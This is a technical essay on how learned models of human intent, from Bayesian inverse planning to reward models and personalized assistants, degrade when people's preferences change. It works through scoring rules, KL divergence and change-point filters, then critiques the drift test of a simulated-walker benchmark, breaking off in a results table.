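# When people's goals change: how learned models of human intent fail, and how to test for it

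## What intent models learn, and what it means for preferences to change

An intent model predicts a person's goal or preference from what the person does, chooses or says. Robots that share a workspace with people use such models to work out which part a colleague is reaching for. Recommender systems use them to rank films and articles, and chat assistants use them to fill in details missing from a request. Most of these models combine the person's current behaviour with expectations learned from earlier behaviour. These expectations help as long as the person keeps wanting roughly the same things, but what people want often changes.

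Suppose a student leaves the same dormitory every afternoon. In the autumn she walks to the library on 80 per cent of days and to the gym on 20 per cent. In January her timetable changes and the percentages swap. The route to both buildings is the same for the first few hundred metres, and then the path forks. An intent model trained on her autumn walks has to assign a probability to each building, and it is most useful if it can do so before she reaches the fork.

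### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning run backwards. A planner starts from a goal and produces actions; an inverse planner starts from the actions and recovers the goal. In words, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of those actions if the person had that goal, multiplied by the probability of the goal before anyone saw the actions. In symbols, with g for the goal and a for the actions:

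P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

P(g) is the goal prior, the probability the model assigns to each goal before using the current behaviour. The evidence from that behaviour enters through the likelihood, P(a | g). Dividing each product P(a | g)P(g) by the sum of the products for all goals makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Before the fork, the likelihood is the same for both buildings, so it cancels and the model's answer is its prior, 80 per cent for the library. Suppose the student then takes the gym branch. She would do that nine times in ten if she were going to the gym, and one time in ten if she were going to the library (she may want the longer walk). Multiplying by the prior gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the library and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the gym, so the model puts the gym at 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent. With the January shares as its prior, it would have put the gym at 97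 per cent after the same step. An outdated prior causes the most error early on, and later evidence gradually reduces that error.

The likelihood depends on a theory of how people act on their goals. Baker and colleagues assume that people mostly take the best available step, with one parameter for how often they stray from it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that people plan only a limited way ahead. Their model updates its goal probabilities with every new observation, and it can still infer the right goal when someone has to go back for a forgotten key.

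The prior also needs a source, but that source doesn't have to be the person's past. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses goal inference to design animated stories, starts with every goal equally likely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes a goal's prior probability inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, so nearer goals are more likely. Neither prior is based on the student's habits, so a change in her timetable cannot make it out of date.

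A learned prior is still useful because early behaviour fits many goals. Before the fork, a model with even odds does no better than chance, while one with the autumn shares is right four times in five until the autumn ends. People use expectations in the same way. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) showed 30 participants clips of a hand lifting, rotating or transporting an object, and asked them to name the action before it was complete. Longer clips, mixed in throughout, taught participants to expect one action by showing it 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 22 per cent. On the shortest test clips, participants correctly named the expected action 57 per cent of the time and the other two 38 per cent. When the clips were 160 milliseconds longer, the figures were 96 and 91 per cent.

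A second experiment by Chambon and colleagues also found that learned expectations can make some judgements less accurate. Participants watched clips of three-action sequences that built one of three shapes. On the shortest clips, accuracy for the expected shape rose from 48 to 65 per cent once participants had learned to expect it, while accuracy for the others fell from 50 to 41. Average accuracy stayed at about 49 per cent because the test clips showed all three shapes equally often, so the learned expectation did not match them.

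### Learned predictors, reward models and assistants

Many intent models have no explicit prior P(g), but they learn something that serves as one. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet on the paths of simulated agents in small grid worlds. They describe the network's weights as its prior, because the weights hold what the training agents have in common, and its numerical summary of one agent's past episodes as the posterior. In their simplest test, they trained each network on a different population of agents. Agents in some populations nearly always repeated one move, while agents in others moved much more erratically. Each network predicted best for the population it had trained on.

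Two details of ToMnet matter once preferences can change. The goal-seeking agents in that work each had a fixed set of rewards, so training included no agent whose preferences changed. The network also processes each past episode separately and adds up the results, which discards their order. Ten library walks followed by ten gym walks produce the same summary as twenty walks that alternate between the two. *ToMCAT* (2025), a successor built for teams of agents, averages the episodes instead, which also loses their order.

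To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of options and record which one each person picks. The model learns to score every option so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If the student picked the library in 80 per cent of her autumn choices, the library's score would settle 1.39 above the gym's. A model trained on her January choices would instead put the gym 1.39 above the library. But the model trained on the autumn data keeps its scores until someone retrains it.

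An assistant built on a language model can instead take a record of the user's past as part of its input. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) study the case of a user who asks for a cappuccino without saying which of six ordering services to use. One assistant they compare keeps a table of how often each service has satisfied this user, another includes the user's last five successful choices in the prompt, and another includes the whole log of attempts and successes. The record may also be a plain sentence. In an example from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a household assistant learns that a user called Avery likes herbal tea best, and later that Avery's favourite is now coffee. The tea is then a superseded preference, one the person has since replaced, and an assistant that still acts on it will bring the wrong drink.

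### What counts as a change of preference

Preference drift is a change over time in how likely a person is to want each thing. In Bayes' rule, it is a change in P(g). The student's walk to the gym looks the same in January as it did in October, but she makes it more often.

Drift is one case of non-stationarity, in which the process that produces the data changes over time. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the usual distinction between a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the answer intact and a change in the relation itself. If the student moved to a dormitory across campus, the model would receive unfamiliar paths, but each path would still indicate the same building as before. Her new timetable changes the relation, because the same first hundred metres that used to indicate she was going to the library now indicate she is going to the gym.

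A person can switch goals without changing her preferences. The student sets out for the library, gets a message from a friend and turns off towards the gym, but the next day her odds of choosing each destination are the same as before. Baker and colleagues open with a similar example: a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand. They built a model for each explanation. The fixed-goal model can explain the turn only as noise. The changing-goal model has a separate parameter for the chance that the goal changes after any given action. With the parameter at zero, it is the same as the fixed-goal model, and with the parameter close to one, it uses only the latest actions to infer the goal. In their first experiment, 16 people judged where a figure in a maze was going, and the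 changing-goal model matched their judgments best, with the parameter at 0.25. But this parameter applies only within a single journey, so it allows for the student giving up on the library halfway through a walk without changing the odds of each destination at the start of tomorrow's walk.

A change in behaviour does not always mean that the underlying preference has changed. Suppose the student goes to the library when it rains and to the gym when it is dry. A dry month will look like a change of habit to any model without weather among its inputs, though her rule hasn't changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychology of both temporary and lasting changes. Hunger, arousal and scarcity alter what people want for the moment, while changes of role and stage of life reorder what they care about for years. The line between a temporary shift and a change in preference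 depends partly on what the model can observe, since a preference that varies with context is predictable if the context is recorded and otherwise looks like drift.

People's choices can also vary when their preferences have not changed. A student who keeps to a habit 80 per cent of the time still goes to the gym one day in five. *ODIN* (2025), which describes a system that turns questions into database queries, distinguishes a user who has switched from one meaning of "total sales" to another from a user with a weak preference, who usually means gross sales but sometimes means net. It recommends offering the second user both. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) likewise excludes one-off deviations and noise from its definition of drift. One gym walk is four times as likely under the January shares as under the autumn ones, which is weak evidence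 of a change if changes are rare. Five in a row are 1,024 times as likely. Real people's shares are not known in advance, so telling change from noise requires repeated measurements of the same person.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The student's drift is sudden. One set of shares holds until a certain day, and another holds after it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a reader who becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices overnight because she has to write an article about them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a 2026 evaluation of methods for detecting such changes, lists the COVID-19 pandemic among the causes of sudden shifts in consumer behavior.

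Gradual drift has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that an old pattern and a new one coexist, with the new one appearing more and more often. It can also mean that a single pattern changes through intermediate ones, which many authors call incremental drift. The distinction makes little difference for preferences like the student's. If she follows either her autumn habit or her January habit each day, and the January habit becomes steadily more likely, her record of walks has the same statistics as that of someone whose shares move smoothly from 80 per cent to 20. *PREFER* (2026), which studies product-review summaries tailored to the reader, simulates incremental drift by shifting weight linearly from one interest to another. Both methods it tests lag behind the change because feedback arrives only after each summary.

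*PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, holds that real drift is typically gradual, fast at first and then settling. In its simulation, three quarters of users move to inverted preferences over three rounds of training and keep them for the next seven. The paper leaves out endless drift as unrealistic. That seems fair over a term but is less safe over decades, because personality traits continue to change through adulthood in the longitudinal studies Kanwal and Tran cite.

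Recurring drift brings back an old preference, as when the student returns to the library before every summer's exams. The common remedies that *ODIN* mentions, a sliding window of recent feedback or a gradual discount on old feedback, are poorly suited to it because both discard habits that will be needed again. If the model has access to a calendar, much of recurring drift can be treated as a preference that depends on context.

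### Scoring predictions before and after a change

Intent models output probabilities, so a score has to reward confidence when the model is right and penalise it when the model is wrong. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is one for the true goal and zero for every other goal. It ranges from zero, which is perfect, to two. Before the fork, the autumn model gives the library 0.8 and the gym 0.2. If the student goes to the gym, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. If she goes to the library, it is 0.08.

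Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For the gym walk that is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and for the library walk −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Unlike the Brier score, log loss has no upper limit, so a model that gave the gym a probability of zero would have an infinite loss the first time she went there.

The size of the change is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each goal, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(g) ln(P(g)/Q(g)). For the student's reversal, this is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.83. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated walker's preferences as changed only if the divergence is above 1. If that threshold is based on natural logarithms, the student's reversal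 would fall below it.

The divergence depends on which set of shares comes first. If she had gone to the gym on only 1 per cent of autumn days and now went on half of all days, it would be 0.64 with the autumn shares first and 1.61 with the new shares first. The second figure is larger because it is weighted by the new shares, which give half the weight to gym visits, and these were very rare in autumn.

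Here are the average scores, before the fork, of three ways to predict the original student, whose shares went from 80/20 to 20/80.

| Prediction | Brier, autumn | Brier, after January | Log loss, autumn | Log loss, after January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn shares throughout | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Shares brought up to date | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even odds, no history | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

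The top row shows a static prior, which either stays fixed after training or keeps updating as if the person never changed. Its scores fall sharply when the person changes, while the scores in the other two rows stay the same. A model whose score stays the same may have adapted to the change, or it may never have used the person's history.

The experiment by Gan and colleagues shows how easily the two can look alike. They simulated 50 users over 500 requests and redrew every user's preferences halfway through. They then tested each assistant on the new preferences and compared its accuracy with a run in which preferences stayed the same. A language model with no user history scored 23.7 per cent without the change and 24.5 with it. An assistant that chose tools by their past success rates fell from 33.5 to 17.9, even though it had kept updating those rates for 250 requests after the change.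 The best assistant, which deliberately retries options it is unsure about and checks whether the request names a tool, fell from 45.6 to 41.6. If the assistants were ranked only by how little accuracy they lost, the language model with no information about its users would place above the best assistant.

In this case, the model's low accuracy reveals the problem. But accuracy is a poor guide in general, because it also depends on how well a model infers a goal from current behaviour. Once the student has taken the branch to the gym, a model with no record of her can assign a 90 per cent probability to the gym, in October or in February. Its scores after the fork will be good and steady in both terms, even though it has learned no habit that could go out of date.

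## Theory: what an outdated prior costs

Until the student reaches the fork, a model's prediction is its prior, so we can calculate exactly how much an outdated prior worsens the prediction. If the student's preferences change from G to G′, a model with a static prior keeps predicting goals according to G while the student chooses them according to G′.

### The cost before any evidence

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that the expected score under any such rule is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. The entropy is the expected score of the true probabilities, and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The divergence is the extra penalty for predicting anything else, and it is never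 negative. For a model that still predicts the old preferences, the divergence is how much worse its expected score is than that of a model with up-to-date probabilities.

With log loss, the model pays −ln G(g) whenever the person picks goal g, and the person now picks it with probability G′(g). The static prior's average loss is therefore −Σ G′(g) ln G(g). A prior refitted to the new preferences would average −Σ G′(g) ln G′(g). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

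Σ G′(g) ln(G′(g)/G(g)) = KL(G′‖G).

The new preferences come first because they determine how often the model makes each error.

Suppose the true probabilities are p and the model predicts q. Averaged over the possible outcomes, its Brier score is 1 − 2Σpq + Σq². A model that predicts p scores 1 − Σp² on average. The difference is Σ(p − q)², the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, so an outdated prior raises the average score by Σ(G′(g) − G(g))². Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) give both results in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*. Unlike the KL divergence, the squared distance is the same whichever set comes first.

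The student now has a third destination, a café. In the autumn she goes to the library on 80 per cent of days and to the gym and the café on 10 per cent each, so G = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In January the probabilities for the library and the gym swap, so G′ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The squared distance is 0.7² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.98, which raises the static prior's expected Brier score from 0.34 to 1.32. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln 8, or 1.456 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

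| Prior | Brier, autumn | Brier, after January | Log loss, autumn | Log loss, after January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.639 | 2.095 |
| Uniform (a third each) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Refitted | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.639 | 0.639 |

After January, the static prior does much worse than a uniform one, because it assigns 80 per cent probability to the library, which the student now visits one day in ten. After a smaller change, it would still have done better than the uniform prior. If a share d of her days moves from the library to the gym, the static prior's expected Brier score is 0.34 + 1.4d, which reaches the uniform prior's score of 0.667 when d is about 0.23. Her library share can therefore fall from 80 to about 57 per cent before the uniform prior does better. Under log loss, the crossover is at 58 per cent.

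The Brier score and log loss differ more when the prior is confident. Suppose the student had gone to the library on 98 per cent of autumn days and to the other buildings on 1 per cent each, before the same swap. The outdated prior would then add 1.88 to the Brier score, up from 0.98 and close to the maximum of two. The amount it adds to log loss would triple, to 4.45 nats, and has no maximum. Brier scores alone therefore barely distinguish a prior that gave the new favourite 1 per cent from one that gave it almost nothing.

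### How much evidence it takes to recover

Suppose the student sets off along a route that she is L times as likely to take if she is going to the gym as if she is going to either of the other buildings. Multiplying the static prior by these relative likelihoods gives weights of 0.8 for the library, 0.1L for the gym and 0.1 for the café. The gym's probability exceeds one half when 0.1L is greater than 0.9, so L must be above 9. With a uniform prior, L must be above 2.

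With the refitted prior, the condition is 0.8L > 0.2, or L > 0.25. L is 1 before she moves, so this model already favours the gym. It will continue to do so unless her behaviour favours each of the other buildings by at least four to one.

To raise a goal's probability from p to above one half, the evidence must favour that goal by a ratio of more than (1 − p)/p, which is 99 to 1 for a prior of 1 per cent. If the prior is zero, no evidence is enough, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. A model can give a goal zero probability even if nobody set it to zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the goal probabilities with a limited number of sampled guesses, each holding one goal for the whole episode. If such a model drew 50 guesses from a prior that gave the gym 1 per cent, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of them was the gym. Their algorithm can bring back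 a missing goal because it occasionally proposes a different one, with a bias towards goals near the person's current position.

This cost should normally shrink as the model sees more of the walk, because the KL divergence splits into a part for the behaviour and a part for the goal. Take two models with the same correct likelihood, one with prior G and the other with prior G′. Then

KL(G′‖G) = extra loss in predicting the behaviour + average extra loss in predicting the goal afterwards.

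Neither term on the right can be negative, so the average cost after the behaviour is at most the cost before it. Steps towards the gym are improbable under the autumn prior, so seeing them raises the probability the model assigns to the gym as the goal.

Suppose the model gets one observation, which points to the right building L times as often as to each wrong one. The average cost falls from 1.46 nats to 0.69 when L is 10, and to 0.10 when L is 100. If the observation identifies the building with certainty, the cost falls to zero. These are averages over many walks, and on a single walk a misleading observation can make the outdated model worse. Behaviour that fits every goal equally well, such as the first few hundred metres of the student's path, does not change the cost.

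Much the same happens when a model learns about a person over many observations, provided the person doesn't change during that time. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses a learner whose bell-shaped prior is centred in the wrong place. The main term in its bound on the extra error falls with the square of the number of observations, so ten times the data makes that term a hundred times smaller. Doubling the distance between the assumed centre and the true one makes the bound four times as large.

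All of this depends on the likelihood being right. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning their way around a five-by-five grid. Their goals stayed the same, but their behaviour changed with practice. A model that assumed fixed behaviour was used to infer the true rewards from 25 possibilities. After 181 attempts, it assigned the right answer a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected by chance. The early attempts distorted the inference most, and because the model multiplied all the evidence together, the later, more informative attempts did not correct it. A model that allowed for learning usually did well, even with some details of the learning process wrong.

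This gives a rough diagnostic. If a model's extra prediction error after a change of preferences stays level or grows as the person nears the destination, an outdated prior is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The likelihood may be wrong, or the new test walks may differ from the old ones in some other way.

### Why the drift gap is not the stale-prior cost

An obvious way to measure the damage is to score a model on walks from before and after the change and subtract. The result is the drift gap. The stale-prior cost compares two models on the same walks, all from after the change: the original model and a refitted reference, which is the same model given the new preferences. For a model whose prior was right to begin with, the two are related as follows (in log loss, before any evidence):

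drift gap = (entropy of G′ − entropy of G) + KL(G′‖G).

The last term is the stale-prior cost. The expression in brackets measures the change in how predictable the person is, and this change can hide the cost completely.

Suppose there are only two buildings, and the student used to split her days evenly between them but now goes to the first on 99 days in 100. The static prior gives each building a probability of one half, so its log loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever she chooses, and its drift gap is zero. The refitted reference would have a loss of 0.06 nats because she is now very easy to predict, so the stale-prior cost is about 0.64 nats.

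The drift gap can even have the wrong sign. If her old split was 60/40, the static prior's loss falls from 0.67 to 0.51 after the same change, which looks like an improvement even though the stale-prior cost is 0.46. If her split instead changes from 99/1 to even, the loss of a model that refits perfectly rises from 0.06 to 0.69, so the model has a large drift gap but no stale-prior cost.

The order of the two distributions matters here too. When preferences change from an even split to 99/1, KL(G‖G′) is about 1.61, but a static prior's expected log loss rises by 0.64. Doering and colleagues set a threshold of 1 on KL(G‖G′), which puts the old preferences first. In natural logarithms, this change passes the threshold and the reverse change does not, although the reverse would add more to a static prior's log loss. They score their models with the Brier score, under which both changes add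 the same loss, 0.48. A threshold on KL(G‖G′) ensures that the preferences differ, but it does not rank changes by how much loss they add.

Some goals are also harder to recognise from behaviour than others. If the path to the student's new favourite branches off late, predictions made halfway through the walk will get worse, even for a model that starts with equal odds on every goal.

The same problem arises well outside goal prediction. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data from new places, times or groups, includes the task of finding heads of wheat in photographs, with training fields in Europe and test fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to pick out, so accuracy might drop mainly because the test pictures are harder, rather than because the model was trained on another continent. To check this, the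 researchers trained a second model on a mixture that included some North American fields and tested both models on the same North American photographs. The second model reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, against 49.6 for the original, so most of the original model's drop in accuracy could not be due to harder pictures.

In another case, the comparison gave the opposite result. *WILDS* examined records of police stops in New York, where a model predicting whether a pedestrian had a weapon performed very differently across racial groups and locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The paper concluded that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. A before-and-after comparison could not have distinguished this case from the wheat case.

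Training a refitted reference requires data from after the change, which is often scarce. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in the goal shares alone prior probability shift, and notes that Bayes' theorem can then correct the old model's predictions without retraining. The correction multiplies each goal's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier two-building example, the ratios are four for the gym and a quarter for the library. Applying them raises the autumn model's probability for the gym after the fork from 69 to 97 per cent, the same result as using the January shares as the prior.

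The short cut needs an estimate of the new shares and a model whose probabilities can be trusted. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), on estimating the new shares, warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. If the autumn model had given the gym a 95 per cent probability when 69 per cent was justified, that error would carry through the ratios into the reference.

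### Updating when the goal may have changed

Suppose a model with a static prior keeps updating its estimate of which of two goals a person has. It starts from even odds and receives 20 observations that each favour the first goal 3 to 1, which brings the odds to 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the person then switches to the second goal and every new observation favours it 3 to 1, it takes 20 observations to return the odds to even and a 21st to reverse the model's prediction. The arithmetic is correct under the model's assumption that the person had a single goal throughout all 41 observations.

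The remedy is to allow for a change before each observation, as the changing-goal model of Baker and colleagues does. With a switching chance h, the model first moves some probability between the goals, then applies Bayes' rule as usual. If p is the current probability of the old goal, the first step replaces it with

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

*Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) reviews this filter as a benchmark for how people and animals weigh evidence in a changing world. The filter reduces to plain multiplication when h is zero and uses only the latest observation when h is one half.

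With a 5 per cent switching chance, the filter's probability for the old goal levels off at 97.4 per cent, however long the run of evidence for it. When the observations start to favour the new goal, that probability falls to 81 per cent after one observation, 54 after two and 28 after three. Three observations are therefore enough to make the new goal the more likely one, whereas plain multiplication needed 21. The filter's first step limits either goal's probability to 95 per cent before each new observation, so the odds that new evidence has to overcome never exceed 19 to 1.

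The switching chance can be lower than this. The table repeats the calculation for other values, each time with 20 observations for the old goal before the change. The last column is explained below.

| Switching chance per step | Highest probability for the old goal | Opposite observations needed | Most it can cost per observation if nobody changes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | 21 | 0 |
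| 0.1% | 99.95% | 6 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 4 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 97.4% | 3 | 0.051 |
| 20% | 89% | 1 | 0.223 |

Most of the benefit comes from allowing for a change at all. Raising the assumed probability of a change from zero to one in a thousand saves 15 observations, and raising it further to one in twenty saves only three more.

Allowing for switches makes the filter somewhat less accurate when the person hasn't changed. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, present a bound on this loss that goes back to Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth. The filter spreads its probability over every possible history of switches. The history with no switch gets a factor of 1 − h for each step, so the filter's probability for what it observes is at least the product of these factors times the probability from plain multiplication. The extra log loss is therefore at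 most −ln(1 − h) per step. If h is 5 per cent, this is 0.051 nats per step, or no more than 2.0 nats over 40 observations.

But when someone does change goals, the filter can lose much less than plain multiplication. Suppose the goal switches halfway through those 40 observations, and each observation favours the current goal 3 to 1. Compared with a forecaster who knew both goals and the moment of the switch, plain multiplication loses 20 ln 3, or 22 nats. The filter loses at most 5.6 nats: 0.7 because the first goal is unknown, 3.0 for the switch itself, and 1.9 for the 38 steps at which a switch could have happened but did not.

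A loss of 0.051 nats is small, but a filter that reverses after three observations can also reverse by mistake. If each observation has a three in four chance of pointing to the right goal, the chance that any given three in a row all mislead is 1 in 64. Over a few hundred observations, the filter would make several false reversals for a person whose goal never changed. Plain multiplication, once it had a long record, would not reverse after such a run. A false reversal does little harm in a list of suggested films, but it may do more in a robot's reach towards a colleague's hand.

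All these figures assume that the switching chance is known, but for real people nobody knows it in advance. A further bound in Koolen and de Rooij limits the extra loss from a wrong guess, and it grows in proportion to the number of observations. If the best switching rate in hindsight was 1 per cent and the filter used 5 per cent, the bound is 0.025 nats per observation. If the best rate was 5 per cent and the filter used 1 per cent, the bound is 0.041 nats, so guessing too low is the worse of these two mistakes.

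A model can instead infer the rate of change along with the goal. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) studies how a model can learn this rate from the changes it has already seen. Koolen and de Rooij also describe filters that lower the probability of a switch over time. That suits someone who settles into a habit, but the model would be slow to detect a change after years of stability.

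Each step in the filter can be a moment within one task or a whole day. When the steps are moments, the hypotheses are goals, and researchers use this version as a baseline for robots that work alongside people. When the steps are days, the filter can track changes in the student's preferences. The hypotheses would then be her autumn habit and her January habit, and each walk to the gym would favour the January habit four to one. Tomorrow's prediction would be a mixture of the two sets of shares, weighted by the probability of each habit. But someone has to include the January habit among the hypotheses before January. If she took up swimming instead, both hypotheses would be wrong. Discounting old training data avoids the need to list habits in advance, but it also discards evidence about habits that have not changed.

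## Simulated walkers whose destinations change

In February 2026, Doering and colleagues tested six intent models on simulated pedestrians, then gave the pedestrians new preferences and tested the models again. A model they describe as relying heavily on learned expectations lost the most accuracy, and their own model, HiVAE, lost very little. Their scores don't support their conclusion that HiVAE copes best with change, mainly because a model that should have been unaffected by new preferences also got much worse.

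### The campus, the walkers and the models

The simulated walkers move on a map of a real campus, where 3,185 nodes represent junctions and buildings and 9,000 edges represent the paths between them. Doering and colleagues gave each of 100 walkers its own fixed probabilities of going to various lecture buildings, dining halls and dormitories. Each walker made 1,000 walks. For every walk, the simulator drew a starting point and a destination and took the shortest route. The researchers trained the models on 70 per cent of each walker's walks and tested them on the remaining 30,000 walks. During testing, a model is given the first part of a walk and assigns a probability to each of the 3,185 nodes.

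HiVAE starts by encoding the walk so far. It assigns each visited node a learned code and adds a code for when the walker reached it. A transformer, a network that relates each item in a sequence to the others, processes these codes, and the model averages its outputs over the steps. A second network encodes the map by combining each node with its neighbours, weighting some neighbours more than others. A small third network merges the two encodings.

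The merged encoding then passes through three stages, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Each stage is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few uncertain quantities and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Each stage outputs a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width depend on the merged encoding and any earlier stages. A final network turns all three outputs into a probability for each destination. Training minimises the log loss on the destination, a reconstruction error and a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a prior. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this training ties the "desires" stage to what a walker actually desires.

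HiVAE takes the current walk and the map as input, but not the walker's earlier walks. According to the paper, the model treats all agents identically. Its weights can store which destinations are popular across the campus, but it has no direct way to learn that a particular walker prefers the library.

The five other models differ in how much history they can use:

- BToM, short for Bayesian theory of mind, applies Bayes' rule to the current walk, using distances to the possible destinations. Doering and colleagues describe it as having no learned record of past preferences.
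- Extended BToM is a variant that they group with the models relying heavily on learned priors. They do not explain what the extension is.
- The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read the walk one node at a time and keep a running summary of it.
- ToMnet, the network by Rabinowitz and colleagues, combines its summary of an agent's past episodes with a summary of the current one. Doering and colleagues do not report which past walks, if any, their version received.

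These are the average Brier scores on the original test walks, where lower is better.

| Model | 25% of the walk | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.740 | 0.420 |
| Extended BToM | 0.890 | 0.829 | 0.687 | 0.393 |
| GRU | 1.536 | 1.585 | 1.456 | 0.540 |
| LSTM | 1.189 | 1.161 | 1.117 | 0.421 |
| ToMnet | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

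A model that assigned every node equal probability would score 1.00. The two recurrent networks do worse than that for most of the walk, which means they concentrate probability on the wrong nodes. The Bayesian models start close to 1.00 and improve as the walker nears the destination, as expected when many routes begin the same way.

HiVAE's scores hardly change along the walk. After a quarter of the route, its average was 0.104. A model whose first choice is wrong scores at least 0.5 on that walk, so HiVAE's first choice was right on at least 79 per cent of walks. Watching almost all of the remaining route improved its average by only 0.002. Doering and colleagues support HiVAE's lead with a significance test that compares it with Extended BToM on only ten of the 30,000 walks, but the lead is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation anyway. How HiVAE could identify the destination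 so early still needs explaining.

The same group's next simulator makes this early accuracy more surprising. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) used only 24 possible destinations and let walkers choose among several short routes. Their best learned model, which was also given 15 of the walker's other walks, named the right destination 24 per cent of the time after 30 per cent of the route, 36 per cent at the halfway point and 59 per cent after 90 per cent of the route. They treat a Bayesian model with a prior based on the walker's past visits as an approximate upper bound. That model reached 35 per cent at the halfway point and 68 per cent after 90 per cent of the route.

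Lower scores are to be expected there, since the routes were less predictable and the models trained on 2,040 walks instead of 70,000. But accuracy rose steadily as the models were given more of the route, even though the learned models also averaged over all the steps. That comparison did not include HiVAE.

### The false-goal test rewards what the drift test penalises

Doering and colleagues ran two further tests of HiVAE and competing models. For the false-goal test, they constructed a walk to each walker's most preferred destination that passed close to the least preferred one. They recorded how much probability each model gave to the wrong destination as the walker approached it. The purely distance-based models were easily misled. The GRU, the LSTM and ToMnet showed moderate increases, while HiVAE's probability for the wrong destination stayed low.

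A model could pass the false-goal test without looking at the walk. Suppose the student's favourite building is the library and her least favourite is the gym. In this test she always ends up at the library, so a model that just repeats her past shares does very well. In the drift test her preferences change, perhaps in favour of the gym, and the same model does badly. A model that relies heavily on a walker's history should show the same pattern.

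HiVAE did well on both. Doering and colleagues attribute its false-goal result to "historical preference information", but HiVAE treats all walkers identically, so it has no record of which building this walker likes least. A low probability for the false goal is also easy to achieve with 3,185 candidates, because even a model with no information would give each of them only 0.03 per cent. The test would be more informative if its results also included the probability of the true destination.

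The group's later test partly addresses this. Doering and colleagues check whether a model ranks the true destination above the one the walker is passing. Guessing would succeed half the time. Over all such walks, their new model ranked the two correctly more often than a network without the walker's history and somewhat more often than one with it. Results for separate subsets of walks were mixed, and the subsets were small.

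### What happened when the preferences changed

For the drift test, Doering and colleagues gave every walker a new set of preferences G′, chosen so that KL(G‖G′) was above 1. They drew 100 new walks per walker from these preferences, 10,000 in all, and scored the six models on those walks. They expected models with learned priors to get worse and BToM to be unaffected, because BToM infers the destination from the current walk alone.

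The next table shows how much each Brier score changed on the new walks, with a plus sign where the model did worse. The figures in brackets are the scores on the new walks, calculated by adding each change to the original score.

| Model | 25% of the walk | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | +0.064 (1.02) | +0.053 (0.96) | +0.376 (1.12) | +0.835 (1.26) |
| Extended BToM | +0.090 (0.98) | +0.281 (1.11) | +0.587 (1.27) | +1.022 (1.41) |
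| GRU | −0.018 (1.52) | +0.017 (1.60) | +0.029 (1.48) | +0.619 (1.16) |
| LSTM | +0.010 (1.20) | −0.007 (1.15) | +0.037 (1.15) | +0.244 (0.66) |
| ToMnet | −0.018 (0.84) | −0.034 (0.71) | −0.034 (0.69) | −0.028 (0.69) |
| HiVAE | +0.021 (0.12) | +0.031 (0.13) | +0.031 (0.13) | +0.031 (0.13) |

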